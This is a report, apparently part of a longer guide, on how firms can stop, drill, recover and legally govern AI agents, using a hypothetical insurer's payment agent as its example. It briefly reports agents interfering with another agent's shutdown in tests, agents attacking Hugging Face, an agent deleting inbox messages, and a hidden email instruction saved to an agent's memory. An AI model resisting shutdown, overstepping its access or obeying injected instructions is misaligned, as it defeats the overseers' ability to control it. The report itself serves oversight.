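According to Turner, the NCSC recommends that firms name the people responsible for higher-risk agents and suggests running experiments in office hours until the controls have proved effective. Someone with the authority to stop an agent has to be available whenever it is running. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx compares deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends, and says someone must be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting".

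At the insurer, the head of accounts payable and their deputy should each be able to pause the agent, block its payments or cancel its run. They know what a normal run looks like and that suppliers can wait for payment. The security team should control the credentials, the network and the connection to the model, because shutting off any of these can affect other departments.

One person should be able to stop payments, but restarting them should require two. A mistaken stop delays some invoices, whereas a mistaken restart could send the money the stop had saved. Mistakenly cutting off a model that eight critical workflows use would interrupt all of them, so a second person could confirm that decision, provided the first has already blocked the payments. Nobody should have to fear criticism for stopping an agent that turns out to be working properly, because people who fear it will wait until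 they are certain, at a cost of £15,000 a minute.

The staff authorized to stop the agents also need to be able to reach the switch. If they sign in to the control layer through the same identity service as the agents, a fault in that service could lock them out while the agents keep running on permissions they already have. A separate emergency account in the payment system would avoid this. The insurer must guard that account closely, because an intruder could use the stop to interrupt the business, or could do more harm by lifting it. Khan's gate requires every approval or rejection to carry a code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

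The first person to notice a fault may work for another company, such as the insurer's bank or a supplier that has received the same payment twice. The NCSC advises firms to make it easy for outsiders to see which organisation an agent is acting for. The insurer should also give its bank a direct telephone number for someone who can stop the agent.

### When the stop should act automatically

Software should stop an agent without waiting for a person when a delay could be expensive, a mistaken stop would do little harm and staff could easily reverse it. The NCSC takes a similar approach to automated cyber defence. Its framework has defenders estimate how risky each action is and identify the lowest-risk ones to automate, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

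The payment run fits this description. The agent could wrongly pay out £45,000 while a person takes three minutes to decide. A false alarm would delay 30 payments by three minutes. Even if only one alarm in 20 were real, an automatic pause would prevent an average of up to £2,250 in wrong payments per alarm and take a few minutes of someone's time.

When software pauses the run, it should also freeze the held payments. It should not revoke shared credentials or cut off the model without human approval, because one false alarm could stop many agents. Automatically stopping work on emergency claims is safe only when staff are there to take over.

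Expiring permissions are another kind of automatic stop. Zhu and Wang note that short-lived or regularly renewed credentials limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing contact with whoever controls it. If the agent's permission to make payments expired after a minute unless the control layer renewed it, the agent would lose it within a minute of the layer failing, even if no stop command could reach the agent. But every brief fault in the layer would also interrupt good payments, so the insurer might prefer to renew every five minutes and accept up to £75,000 of unsupervised payments.

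### Buying a stop

Several companies now sell stop controls, including the MuleSoft and Okta products described earlier. These don't depend on the agent's own software to carry out the stop command, as a cancel button inside that software does.

Khan tested only open-source frameworks because closed platforms run on their vendors' servers, where outsiders can't observe them in the same detail. Buyers therefore can't assume that a commercial product avoids these failures, whatever its name.

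Before signing with a vendor, the insurer could ask it to demonstrate the stop with test payments. In the first trial, the agent requests two payments in the same step, only one of them gated, and a clerk rejects the gated one. In the second, a clerk approves a request after the agent has already made a payment in the same step, and the insurer checks whether that payment goes out again. In the third, someone cancels the run while a slow payment tool is working, then waits long enough for the tool to finish. In the last, several payments are already in the hold when someone triggers the stop, and the insurer checks that none goes out when the 30 minutes are up.

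The results should come from the payment system's record, because a vendor's screen may show "cancelled" as soon as the vendor's software accepts the request, before the payment has been stopped. If a payment goes through in the first trial, the insurer can still use the product but must put a gate in front of every payment.

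## Rehearsing the stop and recovering from it

Trials with test payments would show the hypothetical insurer whether a vendor's stop works, but not how using it on a working day would affect suppliers and customers, or whether staff know how to use it.

### How stopping can do harm

Suppose the insurer stops its payment run after 40 minutes, with the 30-minute hold in place. The agent has handled 400 invoices, but only 100 payments have gone to the bank. The other 300 are still on hold, and the agent hasn't started on the remaining 800 invoices. The stop has worked, but if the finance team confuses the sent payments with the held ones, it will pay some suppliers twice and others not at all.

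Stopping an agent can also erase its record of unfinished work. An insurer's claims agent might have spent a week exchanging messages with a customer about a flooded house. If its notes disappear when it stops, the customer has to start again. NHIMG's *What breaks when organisations use a kill switch for AI agent governance?*, an article in a trade journal on identity security, recommends storing the state of the work separately from the authority to carry it out. The insurer could then cancel the agent's permissions and still hand its notes to a person.

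Similarly, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, says in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that taking a bank's AI system offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening, without a fallback, "is its own operational incident".

### What counts as a safe state

An agent is in a safe state when it can do no further harm, staff know how far each piece of work has got, and someone or something else is covering the work that can't wait. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act uses the phrase in describing a stop button that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state".

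Switching an agent off doesn't always stop it safely. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a heavy load, which may have to put the load down before it stops. Office agents have similar problems.

| Agent | What an abrupt stop could leave | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Payments still leaving the hold | No money moves, and every invoice is marked as sent, held or not started |
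| Hospital scheduling agent | A patient whose old appointment is cancelled and whose new one isn't booked | Existing appointments stand, and staff handle urgent referrals |
| Software deployment agent | Some servers on the new version and some on the old | Every server runs one version that is known to work, and no further release begins |

The invoice agent can stay off for a day. The hospital's agent can't stay off that long because a referral might be urgent, so its safe state requires staff on duty to handle referrals. The deployment agent may have to finish or reverse its work before it stops.

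### Knight Capital, August 2012

A half-finished software deployment cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its share orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

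Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was designed to stop once the order was filled. But in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and never retested Power Peg. When orders with the reused setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth did not stop sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

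Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural step because that code was the latest change. But those servers also still held Power Peg, and further orders now triggered it there too.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to the software sending the orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access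 rule.

Much of this applies to agents. The insurer's staff should block payments before looking for the cause, and they shouldn't assume that reversing the latest change will stop the payments. A simple comparison of inputs with outputs would also have caught Knight's fault early. By the same check, a payment run for 1,200 approved invoices should halt if there is a 1,201st payment.

Other parts of Knight's case don't apply to the insurer. Knight's code followed fixed rules, so engineers could read it afterwards and work out why it had gone wrong. An agent may treat the same invoice differently the second time, so failing to reproduce a fault doesn't prove it has gone. Knight also ran its own servers, whereas the insurer depends on a provider for part of its agent. But the insurer has far more time, because its agent makes ten payments a minute and each is held before going to a supplier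 the insurer knows. Knight's loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a firm like the insurer could lose.

### How many firms have tested a stop

Four surveys from 2026 are relevant here. The organisation behind each one seems to have run and paid for it, and all four organisations sell training, software or services that worried firms might buy.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people for *The AI Security Gap* (2026). Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt AI during a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

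Kiteworks, which sells data security products, drew on 459 respondents for *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026). Among organisations with AI in live use, 23% had never tested their shutdown process from start to finish. This is compatible with ISACA's much more worrying 12%, since a firm that tested its process once and never again would fall into neither group. Kiteworks' headline claim that 79% lack a "tested" kill switch is weaker, because the 79% is everyone outside the 21% who had deployed one.

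The backup company Keepit surveyed more than 300 IT decision-makers. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their recovery plans covered agents, while 32% tested those plans monthly. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, so the other 68% aren't all negligent. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, asked 230 US bankers where they were least prepared for AI risk, and 34% chose kill switches. American Banker's headline figure of 72% combines this group with the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators. Neither figure is the share of banks without a kill switch.

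The published findings don't include how often the tests succeeded, which would be the most useful thing to know.

### A drill in seven steps

The insurer could rehearse a stop of its payment agent as follows.

1. **Choose a scenario.** The organisers decide, for example, that a new model has begun paying invoices with no purchase order. They plant marked test invoices, payable to an account the insurer owns, and write down the safe state they expect.
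2. **Order the stop without warning the operators.** Only the organisers and one senior manager know in advance. A day when the head of accounts payable is away would be a good choice, because the deputy then has to act.
3. **Time each stage.** The organisers note when the first test payment went wrong, when the alert sounded, when someone decided to stop the agent and when the last payment was blocked. If they begin by telephoning the order instead, they learn nothing about detection.
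4. **Check that access and effects have both ceased.** Someone tries the agent's old keys on the payment system, then watches the test account until the 30-minute hold would have expired.
5. **Run the fallback.** Clerks actually pay the urgent invoices by hand.
6. **Reconcile the records.** The finance team compares the agent's log with the payment system's record and the bank statement, invoice by invoice.
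7. **Restart in steps.** The agent gets back its permission to read, then its permission to prepare payments for approval, and only then its permission to pay.

A drill can expose problems that seem trivial in a written plan. Summer Yue, the Meta director whose agent deleted messages from her inbox, had to run to her desktop computer to stop it, according to the America First Policy Institute. An operator at the insurer might likewise find that the stop doesn't work from a phone. The fallback could also fail, because paying the 120 most urgent invoices by hand takes one clerk eight hours. If the run stops at 9:40 in the morning, the insurer needs a second clerk to finish that day.

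The drill can also cause an accident. Knight tested its disaster recovery one weekend in October 2011, and a trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. The insurer should list everything it plants for the drill and remove it all before the restart.

One successful drill does little to rule out faults that depend on timing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends ordering the stop at different moments, such as while a tool is running or an approval request is open, and repeating some of these tests 30 times. One of its own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and its developers never found the cause. A single drill has a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears in one run out of ten, while 30 repeats have about a 96% chance of catching it. Software can run these repeats on a copy of the agent, without involving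 staff.

### Groups of agents and a missing provider

The insurer should also rehearse with all three invoice agents running. If it stops only the paying agent, the other two will keep reading and approving invoices, building up a faulty backlog by the time payments resume. Work that an agent has delegated or scheduled can also continue after that agent is stopped, and *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the stop could set off further activity. The drill should therefore include a task that one agent has handed to another and a job scheduled for that afternoon.

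Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues for testing agents as a team, citing the agents that attacked Hugging Face together. Some experimental evidence supports this. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Knecht, Schaller and colleagues found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent test runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These controlled experiments don't show how often this would happen in a business.

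In the other drill, the insurer blocks its own connection to Provider A, including the console, for a day. Staff then find out whether they can still reach the logs, prompts and contact details they need. Testing the eight critical workflows on Provider A one at a time is safer, but it can hide a shortage of people, because three fallback plans may all rely on the same two clerks. A tabletop exercise, in which managers assign named staff to all eight workflows at once, would reveal the shortage without stopping any of them.

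Investigators may also need a second provider. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness questionnaire what a firm would do if its model provider refused to process its evidence during an incident. This could happen if the evidence contained attack code that the provider's safeguards block.

### Pass and fail

The organisers should fix the criteria beforehand, or they will be tempted to call whatever happened a success.

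| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff freeze payments before the first wrong one leaves the hold | A wrong payment reaches the bank |
| Access | The payment system refuses every key the agents held | Any key still works |
| Effects | Nothing leaves after the freeze, and every request has a known status | A payment leaves, or its status stays unknown |
| Fallback | Clerks pay all 120 urgent invoices that day | Urgent invoices remain unpaid |
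| Records | All three records agree | A difference remains unexplained |
| Restart | The agent pays each invoice once | The agent pays any invoice twice |

If even one line fails, the insurer should fix the problem and repeat the drill. It shouldn't punish managers for failing, because they would then choose easier scenarios.

### Undoing what the agent did

After a real incident, the insurer has to preserve the evidence before it repairs anything, because repairs change the records. It should copy the logs, the agent's memory and settings, and the held payments to a place the agent can't reach. Many firms would struggle to gather this evidence. In Kiteworks' survey, half of the organisations couldn't produce, within one working day, a complete record of what their AI had accessed.

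Staff can then list what the agent did, using the payment system's record as well as the agent's own. The list has to include anything based on those actions, such as the cash forecast that another agent produced. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. These links would let the insurer trace every payment that followed from a false purchase order.

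The next step is to sort the actions by how far the insurer can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes.

| Class | Example at the insurer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The agent read an invoice | Nothing |
| Restorable | It changed a private note, and the old version survives | Put the old version back |
| Compensable | It overpaid a regular supplier | Deduct the excess from the next invoice |
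| Hard to recover | It removed a colleague's access | Ask an administrator to review and restore it |
| Irreversible | It sent a customer's medical details to a stranger | Tell the customer and limit further harm |

They count a restoration as exact only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it already exists, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Much business activity fails the third condition.

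Even a perfect restoration can erase legitimate work done after the agent acted. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then made a legitimate edit, and the researchers restored the saved original. This erased the later edit every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Similarly, in a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added afterwards.

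The insurer would make this mistake if it restored its supplier list from that morning's backup. Doing so would remove the agent's false bank details, but also every correct change the finance team had made since the backup. It is safer to reverse only the agent's changes, and to have a person decide what to do with any record that someone has altered since the agent did.

The experiments used small artificial files and made one change at a time, so they show that the problem exists but don't measure how common it is. Assigning the classes also takes judgment. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 tools with an AI system's help, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75, and he rated 67 of the others as harder to reverse than the draft had. When the insurer's staff disagree about an action, they should probably assume the class that is harder to reverse.

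### Whether to give the agent its authority back

Restarting an agent can bring the fault back. If a hidden instruction in an email caused the wrong payments and the agent saved it to memory, a fresh copy will read the same memory and may make the same mistake. *Safe AI Evaluation* therefore requires checking the configuration and reviewing any saved state the agent will reuse before a restart. The insurer must also give the agent an up-to-date list of completed payments.

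A short trial isn't enough to show that the fault has gone. If an unfixed fault affected 1% of invoices, a batch of 50 would still come out clean about 60% of the time. A batch of about 300 would bring that chance down to 5%. The insurer can run past invoices through the agent with payments switched off, starting with the ones the agent got wrong.

If the agent passes and staff understand the cause, two people can approve restoring its permission to pay. If nobody has found the cause, the agent could go back to reading and matching invoices while ordinary software makes the payments, perhaps permanently. The suppliers who sent the 800 untouched invoices can wait one working day for that decision. After that, somebody has to start paying them another way.

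## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

The hypothetical insurer can decide when to stop its payment agent and when to restart it. But a regulator or a government may also want the agent stopped, and a customer may sue because nobody stopped it in time. The law therefore has to settle who must be able to stop an AI system, who may order a stop, and who pays if a stop comes too late or itself causes harm, but most countries have settled only some of these questions.

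### How the law differs between countries

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compared 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, include a way to stop a running system. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or cancelling a customer's licence.

| Place | Who must be able to stop a system, or must stop it | Who may order a stop | What triggers the order |
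|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of high-risk systems must build in a stop, and deployers must suspend use if they see a risk | National authorities, by ordering withdrawal or recall; the European Commission, for general-purpose models | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or a breach of the rules |
| South Korea | Nobody in advance, though a minister may recommend an emergency shutdown function | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
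| Vietnam | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | The responsible state agency | A serious incident |
| China | Providers must stop illegal content, and human-like chat services must limit or stop the service on a major security threat | Regulators, by suspending the service | Refusal to correct a fault, or serious circumstances |
| US (federal) | Nobody under an AI law | Nobody under an AI law | None |

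The provisions, which Perez reprints, support these entries, but some contain little detail. Korea's law uses the word "request", though the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The request can go to a company that only uses the technology, so a Korean firm running agents could receive one. None of the 40 texts specifies who may let a stopped system back into service.

The count of seven includes laws that have passed but don't yet apply. It covers only AI instruments, so it leaves out financial regulation, and it includes nothing from the UK.

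The US used an export control, not a power to stop AI, to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026. A voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September recommends internal controls and outside audits but doesn't mention halting a system. California and New York require the largest developers to report serious safety incidents, but neither state gives the office that receives the reports power to intervene.

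Under a Californian law, if a business customer modifies a generative AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out. The customer must also stop using the system.

### Which agents the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system could endanger people even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the national authority.

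The duties in Article 14 don't yet bind high-risk systems, although vendors of stop controls sometimes claim they do. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them a few days beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys. A firm may still have other good reasons to buy a stop control now.

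Even then, whether the Act treats a system as high-risk will depend on the system's purpose, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that set the price of a person's life or health insurance would fall within the list of high-risk uses, but the insurer's payment agent does not, although it moves £1.8 million a day. The Act would apply to a UK insurer only if the insurer did business in the EU or the agent's output affected people there.

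A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. If the insurer took a general-purpose agent and set it to pricing life policies, the Act would normally treat the insurer as the provider of a high-risk system. The insurer would then have to make sure the stop worked, even though Provider A still ran the model. Perez points out that this can move the duty to the company less able to carry it out. The original provider must give the new provider some technical help, but mainly so that the new provider can show that it complies with the Act. The insurer's contract should therefore require Provider A to help stop the agent.

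The duty to suspend has a similar weakness. A deployer has to judge the risk from the provider's instructions about a model the deployer can't inspect. Perez proposes giving deployers access to the provider's testing records, which the provider now has to show only to authorities that ask for them. A large customer is already free to ask for the same records before it signs a contract.

Public authorities can act too, but slowly. A national authority that finds a system dangerous can give the company responsible up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. An agent working at the payment agent's pace would pay out £27 million in that time. The Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model, and the postponement of the high-risk duties doesn't affect this power. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of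 its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission used this power against Provider A's model, all eight of the insurer's critical workflows on that model could stop, including those unrelated to the risk.

### What financial supervisors can do about a supplier

Financial supervisors can also reach AI suppliers by regulating a bank's or an insurer's dependence on them, without regulating AI as such. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms in the EU to assess concentration risk and plan how they would leave a supplier. It also lets the EU's financial supervisory authorities designate certain technology suppliers as critical to the whole financial sector.

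An EU overseer can then inspect a designated supplier, demand information and make recommendations, but it can't order the supplier to switch anything off. If the supplier ignores a serious risk, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order would go to the insurer's EU counterparts, and a firm without a working exit plan would have to either disobey its supervisor or stop its own business. Perez's survey of 40 instruments doesn't include DORA, so it understates how far European authorities can already force a stop in finance.

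The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. European supervisors could therefore inspect the clouds on which many models run, and some of the companies that resell them, but not yet the two best-known model companies. The authorities revise the list every year, so a firm should check the current version.

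The UK has a comparable regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then test its resilience, report serious incidents and show the regulators how it would cope with a failure. The regulators can direct it to act and can ultimately restrict the services it sells to financial firms, a more direct power than the EU overseer has.

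The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury hadn't designated anyone. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers the sector depends on most.

Designation wouldn't relieve the insurer of its own duties. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK insurers' finances, expects them to have an exit plan for every important outsourcing arrangement. The plan has to cover a "stressed" exit, when the supplier has failed and can't help with the move, so a plan that depends on six months of cooperation from Provider A isn't enough.

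### Bills in the US Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government the power to order a stop, which it now lacks. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, provided the company also earns at least $500 million a year from the technology. The bill would not cover the insurer or nearly any other deployer, though it might cover the insurer's largest suppliers.

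Those suppliers would have to be able to block an account, disable a single capability, reduce the system's computing power or shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after an incident such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model and its records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then inspect. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine for violating an emergency order at $20 million a day.

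In early October the bill was still with a House subcommittee, and Moran was its only cosponsor. It will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would matter more directly to firms that run agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the US government, for guidelines on finding agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the bill on 9 September, and IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that they had introduced it by 21 September. Such guidelines often end up in contracts and audits even when they are voluntary.

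A third House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senators were meanwhile negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model. President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, so none of these proposals is close to becoming law.

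### Whether a government should be able to order a shutdown

According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's main argument is that no law requires AI companies to keep a way to shut down their own systems, even as those systems start to carry out financial transactions or control transport. A company racing its competitors may put off building a shutdown control because it brings no return until something goes wrong.

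Perez offers some evidence that people often lack the means to stop an AI system. Two language models from different companies classified 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. In most cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, someone could have intervened but had no clear authority to do so. In incidents involving agents and physical machines, people usually lacked the technical ability to stop the system.

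The 80% figure is less alarming than it looks, because the database records harms and may omit systems that someone switched off in time. The coding rules also assigned every deepfake case to the "missing authority" group in advance. But the finding about agents doesn't depend on that rule, and it supports a duty to build ways to stop them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that such a law would work. He told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use it quickly against a real intrusion, and that it was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as a safe level and stop competing to do better. That could happen, but it doesn't seem like a reason to have no minimum at all.

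A more serious objection for deployers is that an order against one model cuts off every business that depends on it. If 60 insurers shared Provider A, a full shutdown would stop all 60 at once, just as an outage would. This might well do more harm than the order was meant to prevent, particularly if hospitals or payment systems used the same model.

The bill partly addresses this objection. Officials could start with one account or one capability, and could require developers to be ready to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing those requirements. But an earlier version may behave differently from the one the insurer tested, so the payment agent might keep running and make new mistakes.

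The time limits would do little to reassure customers. A provider would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and five days is well beyond the payment agent's limit of one working day. Perez also notes that the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

The objection applies much more to the power to order a shutdown than to the duty to be able to carry one out. There is a strong case for requiring fine controls, because a provider that could block one group of users or one dangerous capability would have less reason to cut off the rest. Anthropic couldn't block just one group of users with Fable 5. The case for the power to order a shutdown depends on how that power is limited. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but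 through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Perez would have each order name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire after a short period and state what would end it.

Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while their AI is off, and argues that no existing continuity law requires this, but cites only American rules. UK financial firms must already keep their important services within an impact tolerance, whatever caused the disruption, and a government order would not excuse the lack of a fallback.

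### Who answers for the harm

A firm generally can't avoid responsibility for what its AI agent tells customers by blaming the agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong information it gave a passenger about bereavement fares. If the insurer's claims agent wrongly promised a customer that a policy covered flooding, the insurer should expect to be held responsible for that promise.

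A firm may also be unable to defend itself by arguing that its agent was unpredictable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents have made it foreseeable that an agent may exceed its instructions. Negligence law usually asks whether a firm could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. On that view, a firm that let an agent make payments without a limit or a way to cancel its authority would struggle to defend itself. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system for registering agents, which they say would solve this problem, and courts have not yet tested the argument widely. But it follows ordinary negligence principles, so the insurer would be unwise to rely on a court rejecting it.

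The supplier may share liability. In July 2024 a US court allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. The court did not rule on whether Workday was liable. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. That case could show what courts expect of a provider, but it may take years.

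The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets a court consider that a product can keep learning after it is sold. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damaged private property and lost personal data, so it wouldn't help an insurer whose agent had paid the wrong supplier. The insurer would have to rely on its contract with the provider, and should read the clause that caps the provider's liability before giving the agent access to a £10 million account.

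Stopping an agent can also create liability. If the insurer switches off its claims agent and nobody registers a customer's flood damage for a week, the customer's complaint is against the insurer. That is true even if Provider A caused the stop or a government ordered it, because a regulated firm remains responsible for work it has outsourced. The contract would determine whether the insurer could recover its losses from Provider A, and providers often exclude liability for events outside their control.

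A company that fails to stop an agent, or delays because stopping will annoy customers, may face a separate legal penalty. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### What a deployer should be able to show an auditor

An auditor can't judge oversight from a policy document, because it describes what people should do. The insurer needs records that staff and systems made at the time, preferably stored where the agent can't alter them.

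| What the auditor may ask | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the insurer treat this agent as outside the high-risk rules? | A dated note of its purpose and whom it affects, with a review after each change of use | The vendor's label |
| Who could have stopped it at 10 am last Tuesday? | The rota, and the payment system's list of who held that power | A policy that names a department |
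| Does the stop work? | Timed drill results from the payment system, including failures and repairs | A certificate from the vendor |
| When did staff first have reason to stop it, and when did they? | The alert, the decision and any notice to the provider or regulator, each with its time | A summary that someone wrote afterwards |
| What happens if the provider disappears? | An exit plan, the date staff last tried it and what went wrong | A contract clause promising assistance |
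| Who agreed to the restart? | Two names, and the test results they saw | A log showing that the agent is running again |

The record of when staff first had reason to act is probably the hardest to produce and the most valuable in a dispute. Article 26 requires a deployer to act "without undue delay", and a court hearing a negligence claim would also want to know what the firm knew and when. Suppose an alert sounded at 9:12 and the head of accounts payable stopped the agent at 9:25. If the log shows that she spent those 13 minutes checking whether the alert was false, the delay may look reasonable. Without the log, the insurer has only her memory to rely on. She should also record any decision not to stop the agent, with the reason, because people will question those decisions later.

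The insurer should keep these records for longer than the six months the AI Act requires. In England a customer can usually sue for breach of contract for six years, and by then the provider may have retired the model and the staff may have left. The insurer needn't keep every log for that long, and data protection law discourages keeping personal details without a reason. But records of approvals, stops, restarts and drill results take up little space and contain little about customers.

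The auditor should choose which payments to examine, because the insurer will tend to pick ones with complete files. The auditor can draw 25 payments at random from the bank statement and ask for the invoice, the permission check and the name of the person on duty for each. Sampling from the bank statement can also reveal payments that never appeared in the agent's log.

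## Weighing oversight against productivity

Reviewing payments, running drills and keeping records take staff time, which is largely what firms hope to save by using agents. A firm needs a rough idea of how much time its agents save before it can judge how much it can spend on oversight. The best measurements of these savings come from software development, where companies adopted agents early and every change to the code leaves a dated record.

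### What software developers have gained

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

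Some of that increase came from changes that affected everyone at the company. To exclude these, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same period among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two other methods gave average gains after adoption of 14% to 18%, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

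The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company was unusually favourable for AI, with many new projects and no limit on developers' spending on the tools. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and the tools' cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

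More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but only 30% more releases. The gain shrank at each stage for agents that work alongside a developer:

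| Measure of output | Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers had published more new apps since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The study leaves out software that companies build for themselves and doesn't measure quality directly, so it can't show whether an insurer's own developers finish more useful work.

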